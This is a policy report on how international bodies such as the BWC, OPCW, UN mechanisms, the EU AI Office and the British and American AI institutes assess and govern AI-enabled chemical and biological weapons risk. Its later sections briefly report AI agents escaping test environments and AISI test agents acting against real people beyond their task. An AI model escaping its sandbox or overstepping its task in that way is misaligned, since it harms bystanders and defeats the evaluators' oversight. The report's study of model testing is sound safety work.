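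Some governments also asked for the scientists' reports to be adopted by consensus. Others replied that a scientific finding differs from a political decision, and many accepted that a report could set out opposing views, according to CBW Events (2026). At a side event to the August session, scientific advisers from other bodies likewise said that a final report can openly record dissent, and speakers agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory (UNIDIR, 2026). Experts will disagree about how much help an AI model gives an attacker. If each of them had to approve every sentence, the committee could probably publish only findings too general for any government to learn much from.

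In 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate such a body, with AI as their subject. The group was larger than the proposed committee, and its makeup shows that scientists outside the few countries developing the leading models are willing to advise on AI and biology. The simulation did not include the political obstacles a real committee could face, since no government could block an appointment or reject the advice because it disliked the conclusion. Experience in giving advice also does not equip a committee to test a model, which requires computing power, access to the system with its safeguards off and, for some questions, laboratory trials.

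AI companies are already willing to talk to BWC members. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature. Three days later, according to UNODA, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed delegates on what current systems can and cannot do in biology. American and Chinese developers sat on the same panel, which is not easy to arrange elsewhere. But the briefing was a 45-minute side event with one outside expert, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A standing committee could compare the companies' accounts with independent research and ask follow-up questions the next year, although it could not oblige a company to answer.

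The draft allows other international organisations to observe the committee's work, and delegates named the World Health Organization as an example. An AI agency could attend on the same terms. As of February, members had not settled a draft rule that would require each observer to be a citizen of a BWC member, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The rule would exclude very few people in practice.

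At that session the members also agreed to give the ISU a larger role, but left the number of new staff blank.

### The American plan to verify the treaty with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not describe the system or say who would run it. That December the State Department sent Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary for arms control, to a side event on the plan in Geneva, when many aspects of it were still unresolved. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, on AI tools for carrying out the treaty. In its programme, UNODA promised "near-term, practical applications", with further uses as models mature and more data becomes available, a much more modest aim than verifying the whole treaty.

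The simplest version would be software that reads the confidence-building reports. Members have filed more than 2,300 of them since 1987, in six languages, and hardly anyone reads them all. A language model could translate them, flag any laboratory that disappears from a country's list, and compare the list with scientific papers from the same country. Members can already see every report, so they would not need new legal powers. The software would be cheap, and the larger governments could run it on their own whether or not the treaty's other members agreed.

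Verification is much harder, because a government that was breaking the treaty would not report it. Software can look for traces in purchases, publications or satellite images, but there are very few known weapons programmes to train it on. Innocent laboratories also vastly outnumber guilty ones. Suppose the software examined 5,000 laboratories, one of which was hiding weapons work, and classified both guilty and innocent laboratories correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would probably flag the guilty laboratory, along with about 50 innocent ones. Somebody would have to visit all of these sites to find the guilty one, and the BWC has no inspectors.

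Researchers in Hamburg are working on a narrower use. Their project, VERIBIO, trains a model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process, so that it can raise an alarm if someone substitutes a strain that makes a harmful agent. The company would not have to reveal confidential details of its process (UNIDIR). This might partly answer the American complaint in 2001 about industrial secrets. The research is at an early stage, however, and the method works only if a company lets someone install the equipment. That requires the right of access that members failed to agree on in 2001.

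The political objections concern trust. Whoever ran the system would choose its data and decide how suspicious a laboratory had to look before it raised an alarm. Russia and Iran would be unlikely to accept accusations from an American system, and the United States would be unlikely to accept them from a Chinese one. In August India asked for any verification arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all members. An international operator would be easier to defend, but the ISU is far too small to run the system. Some members have also long seen voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from binding verification, and they may see the American plan the same way, particularly since American diplomats questioned the words "legally binding".

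An AI system that checked whether states obey the BWC would not oversee AI, just as the OPCW's use of AI in its own work does not. Even a perfect system would not show how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to make a toxin. The United States can therefore consistently back the plan and reject an international AI agency, and its support for using AI to verify the BWC is no evidence that it would accept inspectors at its own AI companies.

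### Kazakhstan's proposal for a biological agency

States could also create a new body for biology and leave the rest of AI to another institution. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety at the UN General Assembly in September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agency would be based on the BWC and answer to the Security Council.

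Kazakhstan is reasonably well placed to promote the idea. It signed the Nordic appeal of September 2026 and was one of the 18 states on whose behalf Russia submitted a working paper to the December 2025 BWC meeting. It also helps pay for experts from developing countries to attend the Working Group.

A biological agency could help with AI oversight because it would have the specialists that the BWC lacks. An AI agency could test a model, find that it gave worrying answers about a virus, and ask the biological agency whether those answers would work, so each agency would stay within its expertise. The biological agency could also study dangers unrelated to AI, and it would still have a purpose if states later abandoned an AI agreement.

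However, answering to the Security Council would expose the agency's findings to the permanent members' veto. An agency that answered to all BWC members would be fairer, but it would be bound by their consensus rule unless its founders chose another. The protocol that collapsed in 2001 had got further than Kazakhstan's idea has, since negotiators had a full text with detailed powers and procedures. Members who have spent four years on an advisory committee of 25 are unlikely to agree quickly on an agency with its own staff, laboratories and budget.

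If they did, they would have to separate the work of Kazakhstan's agency from that of the World Health Organization, which already deals with outbreaks and laboratory safety, and from the UN secretary-general's mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons. Otherwise, all three could send teams to the same hospital after a suspicious outbreak. The agency would also need its own AI specialists, or a partner that had them, before it could assess a model.

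### Deferring to the BWC

On the evidence so far, the BWC has no body to which an AI agency could defer on testing models. The ISU cannot test a model. The proposed committee could advise on testing, but it does not exist yet and would have no right of access to companies. The treaty also has no protected place to store dangerous results that most of its members should not see. It is little better equipped for inspections and investigations, because it has no inspectors and its members have failed to agree even on the terms for observers at their annual meeting.

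The convention's members should interpret it, and an outside body should not take over this task even when they are deadlocked. They decide by consensus, which makes them slow but also makes their common understandings hard to dispute. If Russia or Iran would not accept a common understanding in Geneva, it would be even less likely to accept one from an institution it had not joined.

Defenders of the BWC fear that a rival mandate would weaken it, partly for practical reasons. The same ministries would have to send experts to both bodies, and one-person delegations already cannot keep up with a single negotiation in Geneva. Donors might prefer a new AI agency to a 50-year-old treaty with a budget of $2.1 million. A government that wanted to avoid verification could argue that the new agency now dealt with modern biological threats, so the BWC no longer needed to.

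The fear rests on the assumption, though, that members would otherwise strengthen the BWC. After the August session, Guthrie reported that some delegates were privately asking whether a different forum might do better. He thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice, since scientific advice and the investigation of alleged attacks would fit within it. These delegates were losing patience because of the deadlock, when no AI agency existed as an alternative. A failed session in December would probably damage the treaty more than a testing institution with no authority to interpret it.

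How much a new mandate would compete with the BWC therefore depends on its wording. An AI agency could test models and tell BWC members, in general terms, when a certain kind of system had become dangerous. Members cannot produce this evidence themselves, and the proposed science committee would be the natural body to receive it. But if the agency's founding text defined a biological weapon in its own words, or let its officials rule on whether a research project was lawful, it could lead to the conflicting rulings that make duplication harmful.

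The timing also makes it risky for an AI agency simply to defer to the convention. If members adopt the science committee in 2027, an AI agency founded a few years later would have a partner in Geneva. If they do not, the agency would have only the ISU to work with until the next regular review conference in 2032.

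## How existing bodies share toxins, investigations and counter-terrorism duties

International bodies already share some of the work on chemical and biological weapons, and that experience can be weighed against the fear that an AI agency would duplicate existing work. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover toxins. The UN and the OPCW have both investigated chemical attacks in Syria. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep these weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, though members of the two treaties already had most of this duty.

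### One poison, two treaties

Ricin is a large protein from the castor plant. Saxitoxin is a much smaller molecule that can poison people who eat contaminated shellfish. The BWC and the CWC both ban them as weapons, the BWC because they are toxins and the CWC because they are toxic chemicals. They are the only toxins on the CWC's Schedule 1, so the OPCW has no routine way of monitoring others, such as botulinum toxin.

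The OPCW's scientific advisers studied how to analyse toxins after a suspected attack and concluded that an investigation could take place under either the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) or the Biological Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2023). If someone used ricin in a CWC member state, the OPCW would investigate. For biological weapons, governments rely on the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which lets the Secretary-General send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons.

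The advisers were much more worried about laboratories than about law. Small toxins can be analysed with the methods chemists use for nerve agents, but large proteins such as ricin also need biological tests, and few laboratories are good at both. The advisers named nine toxins or toxin families that investigators were most likely to meet, seven of them outside the schedules. They thought it impractical for the OPCW to build its own capability for all nine and told it to draw on other fields, including food safety. The OPCW's rules for reporting results also gave too little credit to methods that specialists in large proteins use every day. The UN had no required criteria for the laboratories that governments nominate to its list, and it was unclear how the secretary-general would choose among them.

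Some work was also duplicated. Between 2012 and 2023, four programmes run by the OPCW, a German-funded project and two EU projects held 25 laboratory exercises on toxins. Ricin featured in all four, while some of the nine toxins featured in none. The advisers asked the organisers to meet once or twice a year to compare plans. They also proposed an informal network of laboratories, with one part-time coordinator from the OPCW and one from the UN. They saw no need for a new legal agreement because the two organisations had signed one in 2000.

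This overlap does not put the treaties in conflict, though it has had few serious tests. The closest recent test is the epibatidine case, which the accusing governments took to the OPCW although the BWC arguably applied too.

Coverage by both treaties can also close a gap. Governments disagree about whether the BWC covers bioregulators, natural substances such as hormones that control the body's functions. If a biological design tool proposed a harmful version of one, whoever made the substance could argue that the BWC did not apply, but the CWC's ban would still cover it. That argument would matter much more if states had put toxins under only one treaty.

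### The secretary-general's investigation in Syria

The Secretary-General's Mechanism dates from a 1987 General Assembly resolution, which the Security Council backed in 1988. Under it, any UN member can request an investigation of a possible breach of the Geneva Protocol. The secretary-general decides whether to open one and does not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. The UN keeps lists of experts and laboratories instead of a standing inspectorate. The secretary-general reports the findings to all member states, but according to the OPCW the investigating team may name a culprit only if the original request asked for this and the secretary-general agreed.

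On 20 March 2013 Syria's government asked for an investigation of an attack the day before at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Syria had not joined the CWC, so the OPCW had no right of its own to inspect there. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced a mission the next day and chose the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead it.

The OPCW and the World Health Organization (WHO) lent Sellström most of his team. The CWC requires the OPCW to make its resources available to the UN secretary-general on request when an alleged attack involves a country outside the treaty. The UN and the OPCW had added detailed terms to their 2000 agreement in 2012, and the WHO had signed a similar understanding with the UN in 2011. In the field, OPCW inspectors dealt mainly with the chemical evidence and WHO staff with the patients. Laboratories that the OPCW had already approved analysed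 the samples. Sellström reported to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, which made the chain of command clear.

Access was the main problem. France and Britain asked Ban to examine other alleged attacks, and the Syrian government resisted a wider inquiry for months. The team reached Damascus only on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Ghouta, a short drive from the team's hotel. Syria let the inspectors in several days later. On 16 September, Ban told the Security Council that they had found clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin.

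Sellström had no mandate to name the attackers. He published the direction from which some of the rockets had come, and outside analysts used it to argue that the rockets had been fired from government territory. Russia continued to blame the rebels. The mission had established within four weeks of the attack that chemical weapons were used, but governments could still disagree about who had used them, which mattered most politically.

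Syria joined the CWC in autumn 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and a joint OPCW-UN mission supervised the removal of its declared chemical weapons.

### The joint mechanism and three vetoes

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the treaty. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The mechanism took up only incidents in which the fact-finding mission had found that chemicals were used, or probably used, as weapons, so the two teams had little reason to repeat each other's work.

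Over the next two years the joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions over the findings against the government. On 26 October that year the mechanism attributed the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun to Syrian government forces.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, although they had stayed away because of the danger. But it can't fully explain Russia's actions, because Russia had already vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate two days before the report came out. Russia vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November, the second for only 30 days, and the mechanism closed.

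The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism ended because Russia, an ally of the accused Syrian government, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. The OPCW and the UN had not fallen out or complained of intrusion on each other's work. The OPCW could take over the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria only because its members can decide by a two-thirds vote, as they did in June 2018. If the UN had been the only body with a claim to this work, no one could have replaced the mechanism.

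But the new OPCW team lacked the unanimous Security Council support that the joint mechanism had at the start. Syria refused to deal with the team for years, and its investigators first visited Damascus in February 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). The Security Council was still receiving monthly briefings on Syria's chemical weapons in January 2026, when the senior UN disarmament official giving the briefing welcomed the new government's promise to cooperate, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

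### Resolution 1540 and private actors

Governments that had not joined the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties had no treaty duty to stop private individuals from making these weapons. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) filled that gap by binding all UN members. It bars governments from supporting any non-state actor that tries to obtain such weapons. It requires them to have effective laws against private individuals making, acquiring, developing or using the weapons, and against anyone who assists or finances such activity. Governments must also control "related materials" through measures such as physical security, border checks and export licences.

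A committee of all 15 Security Council members follows how governments carry this out. It collects their reports, puts countries that need help in touch with those that offer it, and holds meetings to explain the duties. It cannot inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, and the resolution does not authorise force, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out. Between August 2025 and March 2026 the committee took part in 26 outreach events and published its first voluntary guide to export controls, according to UNODA's *1540 in Focus* (2026).

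The committee might struggle to do even that much. Its expert group can act on a proposal only if no committee member objects. During a review in 2022, American diplomats said that no other Security Council body had to work under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia had warned against letting the committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge" and helped to block an annex setting out the experts' duties, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council. A United Nations meeting record shows that in August 2025 the committee was still trying to approve a work programme for a period ending the following January. By March 2026 three of the nine expert posts were vacant and the committee had no chair, because Council members had not agreed how to share out such positions. The United States gave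 the annual briefing in the chair's place (Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026)).

### Does the resolution reach AI?

The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use these weapons. It doesn't mention software, but a model that designs toxins could count as technology. The definition only applies, however, to items that are covered by a treaty or international arrangement or are on a national control list. A country that listed powerful biological design tools would bring them under the resolution's rules on exports and security, but a country that didn't could claim that it had no such duty.

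According to SIPRI, governments wrote most export controls for goods, technical documents and conventional software, and it is open to interpretation whether these controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

An online service is even harder to fit under the resolution. When someone in another country asks a chatbot about a toxin, the model stays on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The resolution requires controls on services, but only those related to an export, such as financing and transport. An answer with detailed technical instructions might count as a transfer of technology under some national laws, but a general explanation from a textbook almost certainly would not.

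The ban on assistance is a better basis for action because it is not tied to a list. As with Article VII of the CWC, national laws must cover anyone who uses a model to develop a weapon and any company that knowingly helps. The resolution also calls on governments to inform industry of its obligations, and they could easily include AI developers. But it does not cover state programmes, because its duties concern people who act without a government's lawful authority.

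The committee could clarify some of this without a new resolution, for example in its next voluntary guide. The UAE Mission to the UN has already raised the risk that non-state actors might misuse AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The best opportunity is the comprehensive review due before December 2027, which the Council ordered when it extended the committee's mandate to 2032 (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022)). The last review is not an encouraging precedent, since members disputed the wording on emerging technologies, among other points, and ended up with fairly general recommendations.

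### Training across the two treaties

The organisations cooperate much more easily below the level of the Security Council. OPCW staff work with the 1540 committee's experts on national laws, chemical security and border controls, and in 2025 they contributed to workshops in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. UNICRI, a UN crime research institute, says four of its experts trained 24 OPCW staff in handling forensic evidence in April 2026, with EU funding.

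The OPCW and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit held their first joint event in May 2026, 29 years after the CWC entered into force, according to the OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General to the 81st Session*. The event was a four-day workshop on policy and diplomacy for young scientists from developing countries, at the OPCW's technical centre near The Hague. The programme included AI and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. The OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for a Workshop on Policy and Diplomacy for Scientists* (2026) cites toxins as a particular reason for the two bodies to work together. The OPCW offered to fund up to 13 participants and the unit another 12, each through its own selection process.

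The arrangement is a sensible way for a large organisation and a very small one to share costs, and neither needed its members to vote on changing its mandate. But it produced only 25 sponsored places. The workshop taught scientists about the treaties, which is far easier than agreeing on who may see a dangerous test result.

### Lessons for an AI agency

Sellström's mission worked well once it had access, largely because the organisations had agreed on the terms beforehand. Ban had the legal authority, and written agreements let him borrow specialists from the OPCW and the WHO within days. An AI agency could make a similar arrangement. If its testers found that a model gave plausible instructions for a nerve agent, they could borrow OPCW chemists to check the answer, while the agency remained responsible for the test. The agreement would also have to restrict who could read the results,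 because the secretary-general's practice of informing every UN member would be unsafe if the results contained a working recipe.

Resolution 1540 offers a simpler approach. Under its fifth paragraph, nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of CWC and BWC members or the responsibilities of the OPCW. The founders of an AI agency could copy that clause almost word for word. Some disputes about where testing ends and interpretation begins would remain, but a government that thought the agency had overstepped could cite the clause.

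Politics did more damage than overlapping duties in these cases. Syria delayed the 2013 team, Russia closed the joint mechanism, and rivalry in the Security Council left the 1540 committee without a chair. An AI agency would face the same governments, but its founders can choose how much any one of them can block. A joint inquiry that needs a new Security Council mandate every year is easy to end, whereas an agreement between two secretariats to lend each other staff can continue through political disputes as long as members keep funding it.

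This experience is a weaker guide to testing AI models. The investigators in Syria examined an event that had already happened, using soil, rocket parts and blood samples that laboratories could analyse independently. An AI agency would mostly try to measure a danger before anyone acted on it, and scientists have no equally settled method for this. The toxin exercises are probably the closest comparison. Several programmes tested laboratories on ricin while none tested them on less familiar toxins, and testers of AI models could easily make the same mistake if they all choose the same few well-known chemical and biological agents.

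## AI regulators and testing institutes that already assess chemical and biological risk

Several AI bodies already check whether models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and none of them grew out of the weapons treaties. The European Commission's AI Office makes developers assess the risk and report on it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models themselves. An international agency would have to add something to this work and would probably have to learn it from the people who do it now.

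### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. Developers whose models cross the EU threshold must test them and report incidents, but crossing it does not lead to a ban.

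Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission also uses the code to judge companies that comply in other ways, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy institute GovAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might shape expectations well beyond Europe.

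Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. A model can add to it at any stage, from designing a weapon to using it, by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by making an attack more damaging.

A company that signs begins by writing a safety framework that divides the risk into tiers and describes the safeguards for each. It sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, but it sets the tiers itself, including the threshold for biological weapons.

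Before releasing a model, the company must test the version with the fewest safeguards. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous answers as the attackers they have in mind, and the team should include subject experts, such as people with a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Independent external testers must also assess the model, unless it is no riskier than one already tested this way, or the company has searched for qualified external testers and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it can still release the model if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Few people understand both pathogens and language models, so companies may well need this exception for biology.

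By the time the model goes on sale, the company gives the Office a Model Report. In it, the company explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. The Office can ask for many more. For a virology test, these samples could contain information that specialists try to keep from spreading. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

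The deadline for first reporting a serious incident is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to someone's health. Anthropic's five cases of possible weapons research involved no known injury, so they would probably count as what the code calls near misses, which have no deadline of their own. A company has to revise its Model Report after a near miss only if it undermines the argument that the risk is acceptable. Someone could spend months trying to redesign a toxin with a chatbot and lose the account without ever appearing in an incident report. This is a serious gap for weapons, because the authorities need to hear about an attempt before anyone is hurt.

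### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that developers must address. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require corrections. It can also interview company staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

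In late August the Office sent developers its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set covering safety, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another covering copyright and training data. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had answered the safety questions. The Office had since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. She said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

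The publicly known part of this enforcement has concerned escaped agents and copyright. The Office would have good reason to keep any case about a virus quiet, which makes its performance on biological risk hard for outsiders to judge.

Critics think the EU AI Office relies too heavily on what companies tell it. Civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers also decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions.

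GovAI found the same weakness in biology, where developers use different methods, comparison groups and report formats, so the Office cannot easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. Most tests have covered ordinary public versions. Trusted-access programmes, which give selected users different access, have been tested less consistently. The Office also has little information about how companies respond to worrying results. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift and a specified response for each capability threshold. Some of its proposals would need new guidance or a revised code.

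The Office is trying to become less dependent and, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent testers get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay the evaluators' findings. In biology, a company could have a good reason to redact a page and an equally strong commercial one, and someone reading the redacted version could not tell which applied.

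### Where the Office gets its expertise

The Office hired 38 more people for enforcement in 2026. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, comes from Oxford's computer science department, and its scientific panel has 60 independent AI experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office has hired contractors for their knowledge of weapons.

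*The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, one of them for CBRN risk. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won that lot and will work with the EU AI Office for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists FAR.AI's partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The consortium will write attack scenarios and thresholds in workshops with the Office, build tests, and try to get frontier models to give dangerous help. If it succeeds, the Office will have its own thresholds to compare with those that companies choose.

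SecureBio (2026) will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where coverage is thin, and measure how human experts score on them. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, any new evaluation tools are to be "private to the Commission". A leaked test would expose dangerous information, and it would soon become useless because developers may train their next model on the answers.

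Buying expertise in this way is much quicker than building a laboratory, and a new international agency could do the same. But there are few suppliers. SecureBio had already won a contract from the American government's testing centre. GovAI both advises the Office under the CBRN contract and publishes criticism of how companies report to it. This dual role is not improper, and it makes the criticism better informed. But if a handful of organisations write the tests for every government, any mistake they make about how an attacker works will appear in all of those tests.

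The Office appears to have no formal link to the OPCW or the BWC. Under the code, companies report to the Office and, after an incident, to national authorities, but not to the OPCW or the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. Neither body is a partner in the CBRN consortium. The EU funds both treaties through its foreign policy, while the AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department. If the OPCW follows its working group's advice to work with AI safety bodies, chemistry would be the obvious place to start, because the consortium's plans cover it in far less detail than biology.

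### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot require companies to give it access to their models, so it tests only those they agree to share. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned chemistry and biology tests for the institute through a tender called *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*. The institute was therefore working on this risk well before the EU could enforce any rules on it.

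Testing carries its own dangers. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this work, which was supported by the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. An international agency would need similar help, and its members might not agree on whose intelligence service should provide it.

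In the autumn Britain also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The two companies could therefore provide two-thirds of the money for a lab that studies the dangers of their own products. Even if its science is excellent, other countries would want a second opinion on any OpenAI model it cleared.

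The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a taskforce with the defence and energy departments, the national laboratories and the National Security Agency to test models for dangers that include chemical and biological weapons. Few governments can draw on that much weapons expertise when assessing language models. The White House finalised a separate testing framework in August 2026, but it is voluntary and concerns hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

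### What the institutes may share abroad

Until recently AISI routinely saw new American models before their release. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that neither company had confirmed the request. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

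The EU has had more trouble getting access. Its cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for Mythos 5 while officials and Anthropic argued over the terms and the White House restricted foreign use. The agency did not get the newer version, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

These restrictions came mainly from worry about hacking, and commercial motives may have played a part. They do not prove that Washington would withhold a result about a virus. But Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. If American officials want to examine a model before Britain does, they are unlikely to send it early to an agency with nearly 200 members.

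Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Their early joint exercises compared methods on subjects they could discuss openly, such as a model's answers in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents. Open discussion would be harder in a joint exercise on nerve agents. The network has some limited influence under European law, because signatories to the EU's code must take account of risk information that it gives them or publishes, if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

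### What the laboratory trial found

All of these bodies need evidence on uplift. The most direct comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave some of their 153 novice participants access to language models and the others only the internet. Both groups then worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in virus research.

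The main measure was whether participants completed the whole series of tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI did, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, however, and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success.

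The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in one summer, but the result is only partly reassuring. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main measure. Companies have since replaced those models several times. The trial also tested novices, so regulators cannot use it to judge how much a model helps a trained virologist.

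Tests at a computer have produced very different results. In another study from February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems that they could solve without a laboratory. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Zhang was then at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers, and has since moved to OpenAI, as the Hindustan Times reports, but his co-authors included university researchers.

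Both results can be right. A model can explain why a cell culture died, but the user still has to notice that it is dying and handle the next one properly. A regulator that relied on written tests alone would probably overestimate the danger from beginners. Laboratory trials take longer, so if it waited for them it would always be assessing the previous year's models, and it would have to repeat the trials for each new generation.

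### What the developers claim

Most frontier companies now run their own biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a better way to measure when models should refuse. Anthropic uses two thresholds. It has applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because of evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and help for experts. OpenAI classifies its GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry.

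These classifications don't contradict the laboratory trial. Adding safeguards because a model could plausibly help people is a precaution, and it requires less evidence than a claim that people succeeded. The classified models are also newer than those in the trial.

But they are companies' judgements about their own products, and most of the supporting evidence is private. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer either result, since a lower classification means fewer restrictions for paying scientists and a higher one makes a model look powerful. Anthropic has had SecureBio, an outside organisation, review its work, which should catch biological errors that its own staff missed. That review deserves more weight than Anthropic's own scores, but it depends on the access the company grants, and Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed CB-2.

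The tests also limit what anyone can conclude. *BioTIER* points out that most of them do not separate knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe from ordinary dual-use research or harmless biology, so a high score may mean only that the model knows textbook biology. An official deciding whether a release should go ahead mainly needs to know which kind of knowledge the model has.

### Why this knowledge is hard to share

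Good tests of whether a model helps with a chemical or biological weapon are information hazards, and so are their results. The tests have to include the points at which people usually fail, along with the right answers. Transcripts from a model that answers correctly are even closer to a set of instructions. If a tester published even one sentence saying that a certain model gives unusually good advice on a certain virus, an attacker would know which service to use.

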